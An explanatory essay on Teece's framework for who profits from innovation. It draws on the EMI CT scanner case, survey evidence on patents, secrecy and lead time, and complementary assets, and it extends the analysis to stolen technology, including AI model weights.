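# Who profits from an innovation: ease of copying, complementary assets and the value of stolen technology

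## Why inventors often lose the profit from their inventions

Profiting from innovation, a subject on the border of economics and business strategy, concerns how the gains from a new product or process are divided among the firms involved. The innovator is the firm that first brings the product or process to market. An imitator follows with its own version, and an asset owner controls something else the product needs, such as a factory or a sales network. One firm can be both imitator and asset owner, as the most successful imitators usually are. These firms compete for rent, which in economics means profit above the amount needed to keep a resource in its present use.

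In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of his 1986 paper, the economist David Teece asked why most of the profit from an innovation so often goes to someone other than the innovator. Royal Crown introduced the first diet cola, but Coca-Cola and Pepsi followed almost at once and took away any significant advantage. Bowmar introduced the pocket calculator but went out of business.

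### EMI and the CAT scanner

A computerized axial tomography (CAT, now usually CT) scanner takes X-ray readings through the body from many angles and uses them to compute a picture of a single slice. EMI, a British company better known for its records, built the first one. Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer in its research laboratory, began work on the idea in 1967. According to Schulz, Stein and Pelc (2021), in *How CT happened*, he received just £69,000 in funding between his written proposal and the first scan of a live patient, in October 1971. Radiologists were unenthusiastic at first because the pictures were much coarser than X-ray film. But by the end of 1972, American hospitals were paying non-refundable deposits of $100,000 to join the waiting list.

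EMI entered the US market in 1973 and for a while had almost no competition there. The table below shows American market shares for the next few years, taken from Mitchell's (1991) business-school teaching case, *Playing leap-frog with Elephants*. Technicare was an American maker of nuclear-medicine equipment.

| Year | EMI | Technicare | General Electric | US sales of CT scanners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
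| 1973 | 100% | – | – | $7 million |
| 1974 | 98% | – | – | $20 million |
| 1975 | 71% | 11% | 1% | $80 million |
| 1976 | 37% | 46% | 3% | $160 million |
| 1977 | 41% | 20% | 17% | $360 million |

EMI won back the lead in 1977 and lost it for good in 1978, first to Technicare and then to General Electric (GE). *Policy Implications of the Computed Tomography (CT) Scanner* (1981), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, records a profit of $29.1 million for EMI's medical electronics division in fiscal 1977, then losses of $28.7 million and $27.8 million in the next two years. In October 1979 Hounsfield shared the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine. Two months later Thorn Electrical Industries, another British firm, acquired EMI, and in April 1980 Thorn moved to sell the scanner business to GE, which ended up with most of the operations outside the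 United States.

A CT scanner was far more sophisticated than anything a hospital normally owned, so buyers needed a great deal of training and servicing. In Teece's account, EMI could not provide these itself, could not easily contract for them, and was slow to see that they mattered. The winners, GE and Technicare, already sold equipment to hospitals and were known for reliability and service. Mitchell reports that at the end of 1974 EMI had only five people in direct sales and service for the whole United States. GE had the largest direct distribution system in American radiology, and some hospitals bought nearly everything from it. Independent repair firms could not service the scanners instead, because they did not know enough about a new machine in its early years. Several early entrants then folded, leaving hospitals with expensive scanners that nobody could fix, and buyers came to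 care even more about whether a maker would stay in business.

Teece thinks EMI could probably have found a partner, such as Siemens, to supply what it lacked. *Scanner in the works* (2004), an opinion piece in the magazine Prospect, likewise blames EMI's decision to build a full manufacturing operation in America without a strong local ally. But partnerships also carry risks. EMI licensed manufacturing in Japan to its distributor, Toshiba, and by early 1978 Toshiba was developing its own scanner from the licensed design.

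The machine itself gave little protection against copying. Once a scanner stood in a hospital, a competent engineering firm could work out its essential features. Most of the parts (the X-ray source, the detectors, the computer) came from suppliers who would sell to anyone or resembled parts that rivals already made, and much of the mathematics was in academic journals. Robert Ledley of Georgetown University travelled to Britain to look into buying an EMI scanner, then went home and founded a company that built what Schulz and colleagues call essentially a scaled version of it, large enough for the whole body. EMI held patents, but most competitors ignored them and hoped to have them struck out in court or to settle later. Technicare's new owner, Johnson & Johnson, did agree to pay $15 million to end one suit, and GE settled another as part of its purchase. The patents eventually earned EMI's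 successor many tens of millions of pounds in licence fees from the whole industry, but too late to save the business.

GE's sales force was only part of the reason it beat EMI in the scanner market. American regulators began to restrict hospital purchases of expensive equipment, and installations fell from about 480 scanners in 1977 to 270 in 1978, just after EMI had expanded its factories. EMI's British and American laboratories also disagreed about which design to pursue. GE chose a risky design that produced ring-shaped flaws in the picture, then found out how to remove them before anyone else did. A company with a weaker hospital business might also have won if it had the better picture.

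Still, the fate of the other entrants fits Teece's explanation. Schulz and colleagues list twenty companies that entered the market in its first ten years. Eight of them, including EMI, came from outside medicine, and all eight eventually dropped out or sold up, although several had technically original machines. By the early to mid-1980s, firms that had been selling X-ray equipment all along held most of the market.

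### The problem before 1986

In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, Joseph Schumpeter pointed to a conflict between the textbook ideal of perfect competition and innovation in capitalist economies. If rivals copy a new product the moment it appears, its price falls to the cost of making it, and the innovator never recovers the cost of developing it. Schumpeter therefore tied innovation to temporary monopoly, writing that new products are "hardly conceivable with perfect – and perfectly prompt – competition from the start".

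Sidney Winter (2006), in *The Logic of Appropriability*, observes that the argument that imitation wipes out an innovator's profit depends mostly on imitation being "perfectly prompt". Real imitators take time. If an innovator can sell at a price P above its unit cost c for some interval Δt before the copies arrive, it earns (P − c)Δt on a steady output of one unit per period, which may be enough to cover the cost of the invention. Suppose a firm clears $50,000 on each machine, sells 200 a year and has eighteen months before the first rival appears. It earns $15 million in that time, so if the invention cost less than that, it was worth making even without a patent. Schumpeter also thought that large firms innovated more, but Winter finds him "less than clear" on why size should matter.

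Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, traced the copying problem to the fact that an invention is information, which is costly and risky to produce but very cheap to reuse. Any buyer can reproduce it at almost no cost and so destroy the seller's monopoly. Even selling it once is difficult, because a buyer cannot judge what the information is worth until he has it, and by then he has it without paying. Patents help only in part, since any productive use of the information reveals some of it and employees take it with them when they change jobs. The owner can keep the invention secret and use it himself, but Arrow notes in passing that "he may not be able to exploit it as effectively as others". EMI faced this difficulty with its scanner a decade later.

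He did not pursue the remark. In his formal model later in the paper, he sets the copying problem aside, lets the inventor charge any royalty he likes, and asks how the structure of the industry affects the reward. In a simple example, a unit costs $10 to make, and buyers want 1,000 units at that price and 100 fewer for every dollar the price rises. An inventor finds a way to make the unit for $8.

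If the industry is competitive, the price is $10 and output is 1,000. The inventor can charge a royalty of up to $2 a unit, since firms would go back to the old method if he asked for more, and he collects $2,000. A monopolist in the same industry would make 500 units with the old method and sell them at $15, for a profit of $2,500. With the new method it makes 600 and sells them at $14, for a profit of $3,600, so the invention is worth only $1,100 to it. Arrow proves that, in general, the incentive to invent is smaller under monopoly, because the monopolist produces less and already has a profit to lose.

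Arrow assumes that only the monopolist can invent, so his model does not address who would get the $1,100 gain if the inventor were an outsider and the monopolist owned the only factory. Winter identifies this assumption as the gap that Teece filled. Even with a perfect patent, an outside inventor would have to bargain with the factory's owner and would not be guaranteed most of the gain. Without the patent, his prospects are much worse.

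Winter describes the change as a move from asking how many firms are in a market to asking what the innovator needs from others and on what terms they will supply it. If everything else the innovation needs is on sale at a going price, the innovator only has to worry about copying. If some of it is scarce, or if somebody must first invest in a special version of it, its suppliers also have a claim on the rent. Winter admits that he and Richard Nelson had built a special case of this into their own simulations, in which a firm applies a cheaper method across the production capacity it already owns, but had not noticed the general point.

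### Teece's three building blocks

The first component of the framework is the appropriability regime, the conditions other than firm and market structure that determine how well an innovator can keep the profit from an innovation. The most important are how hard the technology is to copy and how well the law protects it. The second component is the dominant design, the version of a product that an industry settles on. Firms then compete on cost and scale, and an early imitator that modified the product may turn out to have the winning version. The third component is the complementary asset, which is anything besides the innovation itself that its user needs to turn it into a product or a usable capability.

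The scanner needed many complementary assets, some harder to get than others. One was a small, cheap computer. When EMI's prototype still sent its data to a remote mainframe and the pictures took until the next day, one estimate put the world market at twelve machines. Minicomputers changed that, and EMI had no trouble bargaining for them because Data General would sell one to anybody. EMI also needed trained service engineers whom American radiologists trusted. These were harder to get, and EMI's strongest rivals already employed them.

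### The thief as an imitator

Teece has little to say about theft. He remarks that written-down knowledge is more exposed to industrial espionage than knowledge that people can pass on only by demonstration, and leaves it there. But his framework covers the thief without much alteration, because a thief is an imitator who has found a different way to get the knowledge. GE got into CT through its own research and by licensing another firm's early scanner. Someone who bribes an employee or breaks into a network is paying for the same thing in another currency, and often paying less. (The victim keeps its own copy, which makes this unlike the theft of a car. What it loses is being the only one who has it.)

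*Appropriating the Returns from Innovation*, an account of the EMI case built on this framework, describes a race in which the innovator tries to acquire complementary assets before the imitator can build the technology. Theft gets the imitator the technology sooner, but it doesn't help an imitator who also lacks the assets.

If someone had stolen EMI's scanner drawings in 1973 and offered them to other companies, GE would have saved some engineering time and could have had its sales force selling the resulting machine immediately. The drawings would have been worth much less to a firm like Syntex, a Californian drug company. We can be fairly confident of this because Syntex lawfully licensed a working design from Stanford University, yet sold fewer than thirty scanners and withdrew from the market. Its machine may simply not have been very good, but Syntex did not fail for lack of a design.

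Theft differs from honest imitation in two ways. A firm that sells a product built on stolen secrets risks being sued or shut out of the victim's home market, so it can lose customers whom an honest imitator would keep. And some thieves, especially governments, want a capability rather than a profit, such as a working weapon or an industry that no longer depends on foreigners. They too need the factories and the skilled people.

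### What there is to steal in AI

Applying the framework to artificial intelligence requires a few technical terms. A modern AI model is, physically, a very large file of learned numbers called weights. Training is the process that sets those numbers: a computer runs huge amounts of text or other data through the model and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question. Both need computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Compute used for training is called training compute, and compute used for inference is called inference compute. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without having trained it. An algorithmic insight is a method or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to train or run. It may fit on a page, or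 it may exist mainly as the working habits of a research team. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Someone can copy a model this way without access to its weights, by asking it a great many questions and keeping the answers.

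## How easily an innovation can be copied

The appropriability regime depends mainly on the technology and the law, so it is the same for a large company and a start-up selling the same product. Teece calls it tight when the technology is relatively easy to protect and loose when protecting it is almost impossible.

His example of a tight regime is the formula for Coca-Cola syrup, because the company can sell the drink anywhere without revealing how to make it. His example of a loose one is the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programming, which finds the best plan when the goal and all the limits are simple sums. Suppose a workshop earns $30 on a chair and $50 on a table. A chair takes 2 hours and 3 planks, a table takes 4 hours and 2 planks, and the workshop has 80 hours and 60 planks. On a graph, the possible plans fill a four-sided figure, and one of its corners is always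 a best plan. The algorithm starts at a corner (make nothing, earn nothing), moves to a better neighbouring corner (20 tables, $1,000), then to a better one (10 chairs and 15 tables, $1,050), and stops when no neighbouring corner is better. Real problems have thousands of variables, but a competent programmer who has read a full description can write their own version without paying the inventor.

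Teece admits that dividing protection into tight and loose is a gross simplification. The syrup formula doesn't fit neatly into either category, because its protection is tight only until someone else gets the recipe.

### How each protection fails

The best-known evidence on what protects innovators comes from a survey by Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, usually called the Yale survey. They put their questions to senior research managers at American manufacturers and received 650 replies covering 130 lines of business. Each manager rated six means of protection from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). The questions concerned what was typical in the industry, so nobody had to give away his own firm's policy. The average ratings were:

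| Means of protection | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, to prevent copying | 3.52 | 4.33 |
| Patents, to earn royalties | 3.31 | 3.75 |
| Secrecy | 4.31 | 3.57 |
| Lead time | 5.11 | 5.41 |
| Moving quickly down the learning curve | 5.02 | 5.09 |
| Sales or service efforts | 4.55 | 5.59 |

The managers rated patents last as a way to protect processes. They rated them higher for products, but still well below lead time, learning and sales effort. Their main complaint was that rivals could legally "invent around" a patent by reaching the same result by a route it did not cover. In food processing and metalworking, many also doubted that their patents would survive a challenge in court.

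Chemicals were the exception. Drug makers rated product patents 6.5 and makers of organic chemicals rated them 6.1, while computer makers rated them 3.4. Levin and colleagues think the most likely reason is that a molecule is easy to identify. A court can tell whether a rival's pill contains the patented compound, but has much more trouble deciding whether parts of two complicated machines "do the same work in substantially the same way".

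Even a good patent gives no protection until its owner enforces it. Teece (2018), in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, calls a patent "merely a passport to a journey down the road to enforcement". The owner has to find the infringement, then negotiate or sue, often at great expense. Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel (2016), in *Appropriability Strategies to Capture Value from Innovation*, describe TiVo, which in 1999 launched a box for recording television on a computer hard drive. TiVo held some strong patents but did not enforce them effectively at first. The box combined familiar parts, so others could take one apart and build their own, and cable and satellite companies made most of the profit. Lawsuits later brought TiVo some profitable periods, much as EMI made money from its scanner patents only after it had lost the scanner business.

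Firms also patent for reasons other than preventing copying. Some of the managers told Levin and colleagues that patents help them judge individual researchers, who work in teams. Others said they patented to enter developing countries that required foreign firms to license technology to a local company. A new semiconductor firm needed patents to trade, because nobody could legally make a chip without rights to other firms' patents.

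Secrecy works only if the firm can sell the product without revealing the method. This is why managers rated it higher for processes, which stay inside the factory, than for products, which a firm wants customers to examine closely. Rivals can also buy a product and take it apart to see how it works. On the same seven-point scale, managers rated this reverse engineering 4.83 as a way to learn about a rival's products and 4.07 for its processes. Distillation exposes AI models in a similar way. Employees can also take secrets to a rival, and managers rated hiring a rival's researchers at about 4 for both products and processes. The questionnaire did not cover theft.

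A firm that patents a method instead of hiding it has to publish a description. The patent usually still makes copying harder. But depending on the kind of innovation, managers in two to fourteen industries reported that patents made copying cheaper or quicker. In many of these industries, managers also complained that patent documents disclosed too much.

Petrochemical firms found an unusually good way to sell a technology while keeping it secret. They designed most of their processes around a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a chemical reaction without being used up. The innovator licensed the process to other companies, supplied the catalyst, and made them promise not to analyse it. According to Teece, a licensee who broke the promise would still not have learned how to make the catalyst. Its most important properties came from its physical structure, and analysing that structure did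 not reveal how it was produced. Licensees therefore continued to depend on the innovator for a catalyst that suited their plant. If one broke the contract, the innovator could cut off the supply, and the plant might have to close.

If an innovation depends on tacit knowledge, which people pass on mainly by demonstration, a rival who obtains the documents may still be unable to make it work. But skilled people can change employers, and a rival who hires the right ones can learn from them directly.

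Complexity can protect an innovation when the law offers little protection. Levin and colleagues found several industries, including guided missiles, electric welding apparatus and food-processing machinery, where managers thought patents gave little protection but said that copying was very expensive whether or not the innovation was patented. Levin and colleagues presume that products with so many interacting parts are costly to reverse-engineer.

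Lead time, the interval before copies arrive, scored above five for both processes and products. Winter adds that even brief secrecy often helps, because it stops rivals from developing the same thing at almost the same time. The innovator can also use the interval to move down the learning curve, the fall in unit cost as a firm gains experience of making something. Suppose unit cost falls by 20% each time total output doubles, and the thousandth unit costs $100. By the eight-thousandth, output has doubled three times and the cost is about $51. A rival who has a perfect copy of the design but has made only a thousand units still pays $100. Lead time and learning can therefore protect profits even when copying is fairly quick and cheap. In the survey, neither had more than a weak connection with the cost or time of copying.

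### What copying costs

Arrow's point that information is very cheap to reuse applies better to the simplex algorithm than to most manufacturing, where a copier usually has to spend a good part of what the innovator spent. Levin and colleagues asked what it would cost, as a share of a rival's research and development (R&D) spending, to duplicate the rival's innovation well enough to significantly affect the market. For a major new product without a patent, the typical answer was more than half in 109 of 127 industries. For an ordinary product without a patent, it was half or less in 67 of the 127.

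Copying also takes time. In 89 of 129 industries, the typical estimate for copying a major unpatented product was one to three years. For an ordinary unpatented product, it was a year or less in 85 industries. In a separate survey, the economist Edwin Mansfield found that rivals usually understood what a new product was and how it worked within six to twelve months. The surveys used different questions and respondents, so this comparison is rough, but much of the delay in copying a major product seems to come after the rival understands the product.

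Patents raise the cost of imitation, measured here as a percentage of the cost of developing the original. Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner examined specific innovations in three industries in 1981 and concluded, as Levin and colleagues report, that patents generally raised this figure by 30 percentage points in drugs, 20 in chemicals and 7 in electronics. The Yale figures were similar, at 40 points in drugs, 25 to 30 in chemicals and 7 to 15 in electronics. If an unpatented drug cost $10 million to develop and $5 million to copy, a patent would raise the cost of copying it to $8 million or $9 million. A patent on a comparable electronic product would add $1.5 million at most.

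Few firms could copy a major innovation, however much they spent. The most common estimate in the survey was three to five firms in an industry, compared with six to ten for a typical innovation. While Arrow's inventor has to worry about anyone who hears of his idea, the firms surveyed mostly had to worry about a few rivals they probably already knew.

### Later surveys, and what ratings cannot show

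The Carnegie survey, which Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh published in 2000, also asked research managers how their firms protected innovations. It covered patents, secrecy, lead time and complementary capabilities. Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2023), in *Innovation and Appropriability*, point out that both surveys concentrated on large manufacturers and mostly left out small companies and the rest of the economy.

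*Innovation, Patenting and Appropriability* (Mezzanotti and Simcoe, 2025) uses a US Census Bureau survey of business R&D that went to more than 40,000 firms a year. It combines the years 2008 to 2015 and leaves out foreign-owned firms. Firms rated each type of legal protection as very important, somewhat important or not important. When the responses are weighted to represent all American firms with at least five employees, 14% of firms rated trade secrets at least somewhat important, while only 5% said the same of utility patents, the ordinary kind that covers inventions. In the unweighted sample, which contains many more firms that do research, the shares were 52% and 35%. These results agree with the broad finding of the Yale and Carnegie surveys that firms value secrecy above patents.

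The importance firms placed on patents and trade secrets varied greatly by industry. In the life sciences, 53% of firms considered patents important and 63% considered trade secrets important. In information technology, the figures were 15% and 38%. Firms that valued one kind of protection tended to value the others too, so they do not seem to treat patents and secrecy as simple substitutes.

*Importance of intellectual property protection, by type*, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' official figures for 2018, again shows more companies rating trade secrets very important (8.6%) than patents (3.3%). Nondisclosure agreements, which are contracts to keep information secret, had the highest share at 10.2%.

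The low percentages are easy to overinterpret. Only about 6% of firms in the weighted Census sample reported any R&D, so most of those that dismissed patents probably had little to patent. The 1.4% of firms that obtained patents accounted for 87% of all private R&D. The Census survey also had no questions about lead time or complementary capabilities, so we can use its data to compare secrecy with patents, but not to check the Yale result that firms rate being early and being good at selling above both.

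The Yale ratings are hard to compare because nothing outside the questionnaire fixes the scale, so one manager's 5 may be another's 3. Managers in the same industry often disagreed. One asked whether the questions about air compressors meant large, medium or small ones, since he considered the technologies fundamentally different. Levin and colleagues told him to mark wherever his answers varied with size, and he returned the booklet with no marks. The survey also left out companies without publicly traded shares, and so most small start-ups, for which a patent may be the most marketable thing they own. Mezzanotti and Simcoe found that firms that called patents important did patent more, which is a useful check on such opinions, but nobody has an equivalent count of trade secrets.

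The ratings are also limited as a guide to the effects of theft, because they don't measure how well secrecy would protect an innovation from an intelligence service. A manager who gave secrecy a 5 was describing how well it worked against his existing rivals, most of whom presumably bought his product, hired his staff or did their own research.

### Who makes the regime tight or loose

Teece's original account treated the regime as something an innovator cannot change. *The Handbook of Technology and Innovation Management* notes that Levin and colleagues made the same assumption, and argues that firms partly create the regime by their own actions. Gary Pisano, a business scholar who has co-written work with Teece, made this objection in 2006.

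A firm can act to make its innovations harder to copy. Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel cite Intel, which has a reputation for aggressive patent lawsuits, and Apple, which guards its secrets as closely as its patents. A firm may also make copying easier on purpose. In 2014 Tesla announced that it would not sue other companies that used its electric-car patents in good faith, possibly because it hoped its technology would become the standard. A company may be willing to do this if it expects to make its money from something else, such as its brand or its battery factories.

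Governments can make innovations harder to copy across whole industries by changing the law. In the 1980s the United States adapted copyright law to cover software, created a new form of protection for chip designs, and lengthened drug patents to make up for the years lost to safety regulation. These laws limited what rivals could do with the technology in the American market, but did not make it harder to understand.

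Teece accepted much of this. In 2007 he and Pisano wrote about firms that choose to weaken their own regimes. In his 2018 paper he advises the inventor of a core technology to seek further patents on new features and processes, which is in effect advice to tighten the regime. But he still treats the strength of the regime as one of the main variables that explain who profits, alongside complementary assets, standards and timing.

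The two positions can be reconciled by considering what a firm can change and how fast. Tesla could open its patents with an announcement. TiVo could have sued earlier, but it could not have made a box of standard parts hard to understand once customers owned it. A firm can generally loosen its protection quickly, but tightening it takes lawyers, legislation or a different technology. The regime is mostly fixed for an innovator about to launch a product, but much less so over ten years.

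The objection is stronger in cases of theft, because a government can make the innovations of another country's firms easier to copy. It can decline to enforce their patents (Teece notes that enforcement is weak or absent in many countries) or send someone to steal their secrets.

### What a foreign state can get past

Patents are public documents, so they leave a spy very little to steal. A government that wants its own industry to use a patented invention can choose not to enforce the patent at home. The owner can still sue where the courts are willing to act, so the patent keeps some value in export markets. In 1987, Congress was considering a trade bill that would have put pressure on countries with weak protection. Levin and colleagues thought a broad campaign hardly worth the diplomatic effort, because stronger laws would make little difference in most industries. They made an exception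 for drugs, where patents work well and the other protections are poor substitutes. A government that ignores drug patents therefore takes something valuable without any espionage.

Secrecy suffers most. The law of trade secrets and the nondisclosure agreement both depend on finding the person responsible and bringing him before a court. Neither is much use against an officer of a foreign service who never signed anything and will never set foot in the victim's country. An employee who passes on the documents can be arrested, but that doesn't bring the secret back. Theft also reaches the knowledge that honest imitators have most trouble getting, namely how things are done inside the factory. If a spy photographed the Coca-Cola formula, a regime that had been tight for generations would become loose overnight, at least for whoever had the photograph. (That person would still not own the brand.)

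The petrochemical catalyst would be harder to copy after a theft, depending on what the thief took. A stolen sample would let him learn no more than a licensee learned by breaking the promise not to analyse it. Losing the instructions for making the catalyst would be far worse, because analysis could not reveal them. Even then, some of the skill might exist only in the people who ran the process.

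Complexity protects an innovation less when the copier has its technical documents. An engineer with only a captured missile has to work out from the parts why they were designed that way. A complete set of drawings and test results would spare him much of that work, though he would still have to manufacture the parts and make them work together.

Tacit knowledge is harder to steal than to acquire through people. A state can offer an engineer a large salary and a laboratory, or place its own people in jobs where they can learn by working alongside the experts. Both methods are slower than copying files, and a few recruits may know only their own part of the process. How much of the value is tacit varies by technology. An AI model's weights are files that can be copied, but much of the skill of training the next model may be tacit.

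Theft shortens an innovator's lead time but does not eliminate it. In the earlier example, eighteen months without a rival were worth $15 million to the innovator. If stolen drawings bring the first rival to market six months sooner, the innovator earns only $10 million, which may not cover the cost of the invention. Theft could well save a rival about six months. The surveys suggest that rivals usually need six to twelve months to understand a new product and one to three years to duplicate a major one, and theft mainly shortens the time needed for understanding. Good manufacturing documents would save more time, but they would be somewhat out of date by the time a rival could use them, because the innovator keeps improving the product.

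The learning curve still protects the innovator after a theft, for a similar reason. A thief who steals the process instructions as well as the design can skip some of the innovator's early mistakes, and in the earlier example may start at $80 a unit instead of $100. He still has to train his own workers and adjust his own machines, while the innovator is selling units that cost $51 to make. A government can keep its producer in business by covering the difference until the producer catches up, but the government then pays for the learning as well as the theft.

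## The other assets an innovation needs

A firm that has a rival's design but is still on the learning curve lacks a complementary asset, experience making the product. Other firms lack a factory, a chain of repair shops or space on store shelves. Teece sorts such assets by how much they and the innovation depend on each other.

A generic asset has general uses and does not need to be adapted to the innovation. Teece's example is a running-shoe factory, since most of its equipment can make any shoe. With a specialized asset, either the innovation depends on the asset or the asset depends on the innovation. Container shipping depends on trucks to take the containers inland, but truck owners depend much less on containers, because they can convert their trucks to flatbeds at low cost. A cospecialized asset and the innovation depend on each other. When Mazda introduced cars with a rotary engine,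 which has a spinning rotor instead of pistons, it needed repair shops with special equipment, and the shops had little use for that equipment on other cars. Container ships and the port terminals that handle them also depend on each other.

An asset's class depends on what the asset and the innovation would each lose if the other disappeared. Teece treats the equipment in a shoe factory as general-purpose, except for the moulds listed in the table.

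| Innovation and asset | Loss to the asset's owner if the innovation disappeared | Loss to the innovator if the asset disappeared | Kind of asset |
|---|---|---|---|
| New running shoe and a shoe factory | Little: the factory makes other shoes | Little: another factory makes the shoe | Generic |
| New running shoe and the moulds for its soles | The whole cost of the moulds | The price of new moulds and a short delay | Specialized |
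| Container shipping and trucks | Little: the trucks go back to flatbed loads | A great deal: the containers stay at the port | Specialized |
| Rotary engine and its repair shops | The special tools and training | Buyers, who can no longer get the car repaired | Cospecialized |

The kind of asset affects who is willing to pay for it. A garage that buys equipment to service the rotary engine loses its money if Mazda drops the engine, so it may want some assurance first. Apple had to give Canon such assurance for the LaserWriter, an early office laser printer that used parts from Canon's copiers. Canon took part only after Apple contracted to pay for a certain number of copier engines, which shifted much of the risk to Apple. A shoe designer looking for a factory seldom has to make a similar commitment.

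### Specific assets and scarce ones

The example of trucks shows a weakness in the test. A container line would suffer without trucks because nothing else could do the job, not because anyone built the trucks specially for containers. If one haulier went out of business, the line would hire another.

A large loss can therefore come from either of two properties of an asset, which people often confuse. Specificity is how closely the asset is tied to one innovation. Scarcity is how slowly its supply can grow when demand rises. If an innovation needs a scarce asset, that asset is a bottleneck and its owner can demand a large share of the profit.

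A sole mould fits only one sole and becomes scrap when the shoe goes out of production, but a competent toolmaker can cut another set, so owning one doesn't bring large profits.

Shelf space in computer shops, by contrast, was hard to get, though the same shelf could hold any company's products. In the mid-1980s, many small firms made computers, printers and software but could not afford to call on business customers directly. Teece quotes someone in the industry as saying, "The point of distribution is where the profit and the power are". The small firms needed retail chains such as Businessland, and many could not get their products onto the shelves.

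Suppose a retail chain has room for 20 printers and 60 makers each want a place. One maker would earn $60,000 a year from a place, the next $59,000, and so on down to $1,000. The chain can charge about $40,000 a year for each place, because the twenty-first maker would pay that much to get in. If the chain doubles its shelf space, the price falls to about $20,000, and with room for all 60 it falls almost to nothing. The price falls because the supply of places grows, even though the shelves are just as general-purpose as before.

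Teece's main argument largely rules out this case. He writes that general equipment and skills are "almost by definition" always available in an industry, and that if they do run short, firms can easily add more because the investment carries little risk. The low risk explains why somebody would pay for more capacity, but not how soon it would arrive. A power station can serve any customer and still take years to build, and advanced computing chips raise a similar difficulty.

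*Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* (Choo, 2026) describes research on Indian manufacturers that faced shortages of electricity, one of the most general-purpose inputs. Some made up part of the shortfall with their own generators, but generators have economies of scale, so this was more practical for some firms than for others.

Some of Teece's advice no longer works when a generic asset is scarce. He recommends that an innovator with a well-protected technology contract for generic assets instead of owning them, because it can switch to another partner if one fails. In a shortage, there may be no other partner. The innovator may then be worse off than if it needed a cospecialized asset. A rotary-engine garage needs Mazda's customers, so both sides have a reason to reach an agreement, but a shop that has other printer makers waiting loses almost nothing by turning one away.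 A thief who has copied the printer faces the same shortage unless he already owns a chain of shops.

Teece does discuss scarcity elsewhere. He calls capacity in fixed supply a bottleneck, says that distribution often becomes one, and makes his advice about contracts conditional on adequate capacity and a choice of sources. But his three kinds of asset differ only in specificity, and readers easily take "generic" to mean "easy to get".

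*Going Headless?* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026), a paper about firms that sell AI products for fields such as law and accounting, defines generic assets as widely available ones that anybody can rent, and gives computing power as an example. That may well be right for a firm that needs only a modest amount of computing power. But because the definition includes availability, the paper has no category for a general-purpose asset that is in short supply.

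They also class a licensed accountant's signature as cospecialized with the AI product that helped prepare the accounts, but the test suggests otherwise. The product may be worth little to a client who needs signed accounts if no accountant signs them, but an accountant could still sign accounts without the product, as accountants did before, though the work would be slower. The dependence is therefore mostly one-way, and much of the signature's value comes from the limited number of people who can give it. A review process built around that one product would be a better example of a cospecialized asset.

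Choo argues that different causes of scarcity call for different remedies. A data centre short of cooling water may face a physical limit. In other cases the resource exists but the firm can't find it. In an experiment by John Horton, employers with technical vacancies were more likely to fill them when software recommended candidates, even though the supply of engineers hadn't changed. Sometimes the right person already works for the firm, but in another department, where the manager discourages good staff from moving. A government that has stolen a technology might likewise have plenty of engineers in the country but too few in the laboratory that needs them.

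Choo also points out that the missing asset may be knowledge inside the firm. A company learns to judge outside discoveries partly by doing its own research. If it has given up that research, it may be unable to make good use of a technology it buys, or even of the inventor if it hires them. A company that steals a technology would presumably have the same problem.

### Before and after the dominant design

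An asset that is almost useless one year can be decisive ten years later. Following work by William Abernathy and James Utterback, Teece divides the life of an industry at the point where a dominant design emerges. Before then, firms make very different products in small numbers on general equipment and compete mainly on design, whereas afterwards they compete mainly on price. The Ford Model T and the Douglas DC-3 airliner were dominant designs in their industries.

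Sales volume accounts for much of the difference. If special tooling costs $10 million and saves $100 on every car, it pays for itself after 100,000 cars. A firm that sells 5,000 cars a year would need twenty years to recover its investment, and would lose most of it if buyers turned to another design in the meantime. A firm that sells 200,000 a year recovers its investment in six months, and a rival without the tooling has to match its prices while spending more to make each car.

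Teece advises an innovator whose product is easy to copy to keep the design open at first and stay close to its customers. An innovator that commits to a design too early can end up with the wrong factories.

The Comet, made by the British firm de Havilland, was the first jet airliner. It began carrying paying passengers in 1952, about six years before the Boeing 707 did in 1958, though Teece puts the lead at about two years. De Havilland had put a design with technical and commercial flaws into production. In 1954 two Comets broke up in the air because of metal fatigue, and the fleet stopped flying. By then the company had sunk its capital into the wrong aircraft and lost much of its reputation, and it could not switch to the design that Boeing made dominant. Douglas took second place. An aircraft maker cannot easily avoid this problem by trying several designs first. Teece says that when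 a large airliner costs more than a billion dollars to develop, only variations on one theme are possible.

The case is better evidence for the danger of committing early than for the importance of factories later, because an airliner that broke up in flight would have failed at any stage of its industry's development. EMI's experience suggests that Teece goes too far when he says that complementary assets "do not loom large" in the early period. Hospitals needed training and repairs from the first scanner onwards, while the makers were still arguing about the design. His claim seems right for factories and tooling, where the saving depends on volume, but less convincing for service and reputation when a customer is spending a large sum on an unfamiliar machine. Teece thinks the pattern suits mass markets better than small ones, where several designs may survive and firms go on using general-purpose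 equipment.

The value of stolen technology also depends on when it is stolen. Someone who stole the Comet's drawings in 1952 would have copied its flaws. The 707's drawings would have given a thief the right design in 1958, but by then he would also have needed to build the aircraft in large numbers at a competitive cost.

### Making the neighbouring stage compete

Teece originally advised innovators with easily copied products to own the critical assets, or at least a minority share in them if money was short. Jacobides, Knudsen and Augier (2006), in *Benefiting from innovation*, argue that innovators can sometimes do better without owning these assets. They split cospecialization into complementarity, meaning how much more two things are worth together than apart, and mobility, meaning how easily either side can change partners. Mazda and its repair shops had high complementarity and low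 mobility, so each depended on the other.

The innovator wants to keep the complementarity but have many possible partners. It can encourage many firms to enter the neighbouring stage of production, for instance by publishing the technical details they need to make compatible parts. Those firms then compete with one another, while the innovator remains hard to replace. Google did something similar in mobile phones. According to Teece's 2018 paper, Google supplied the Android operating system to many handset makers, which competed away their profits while Google collected the revenue from mobile advertising.

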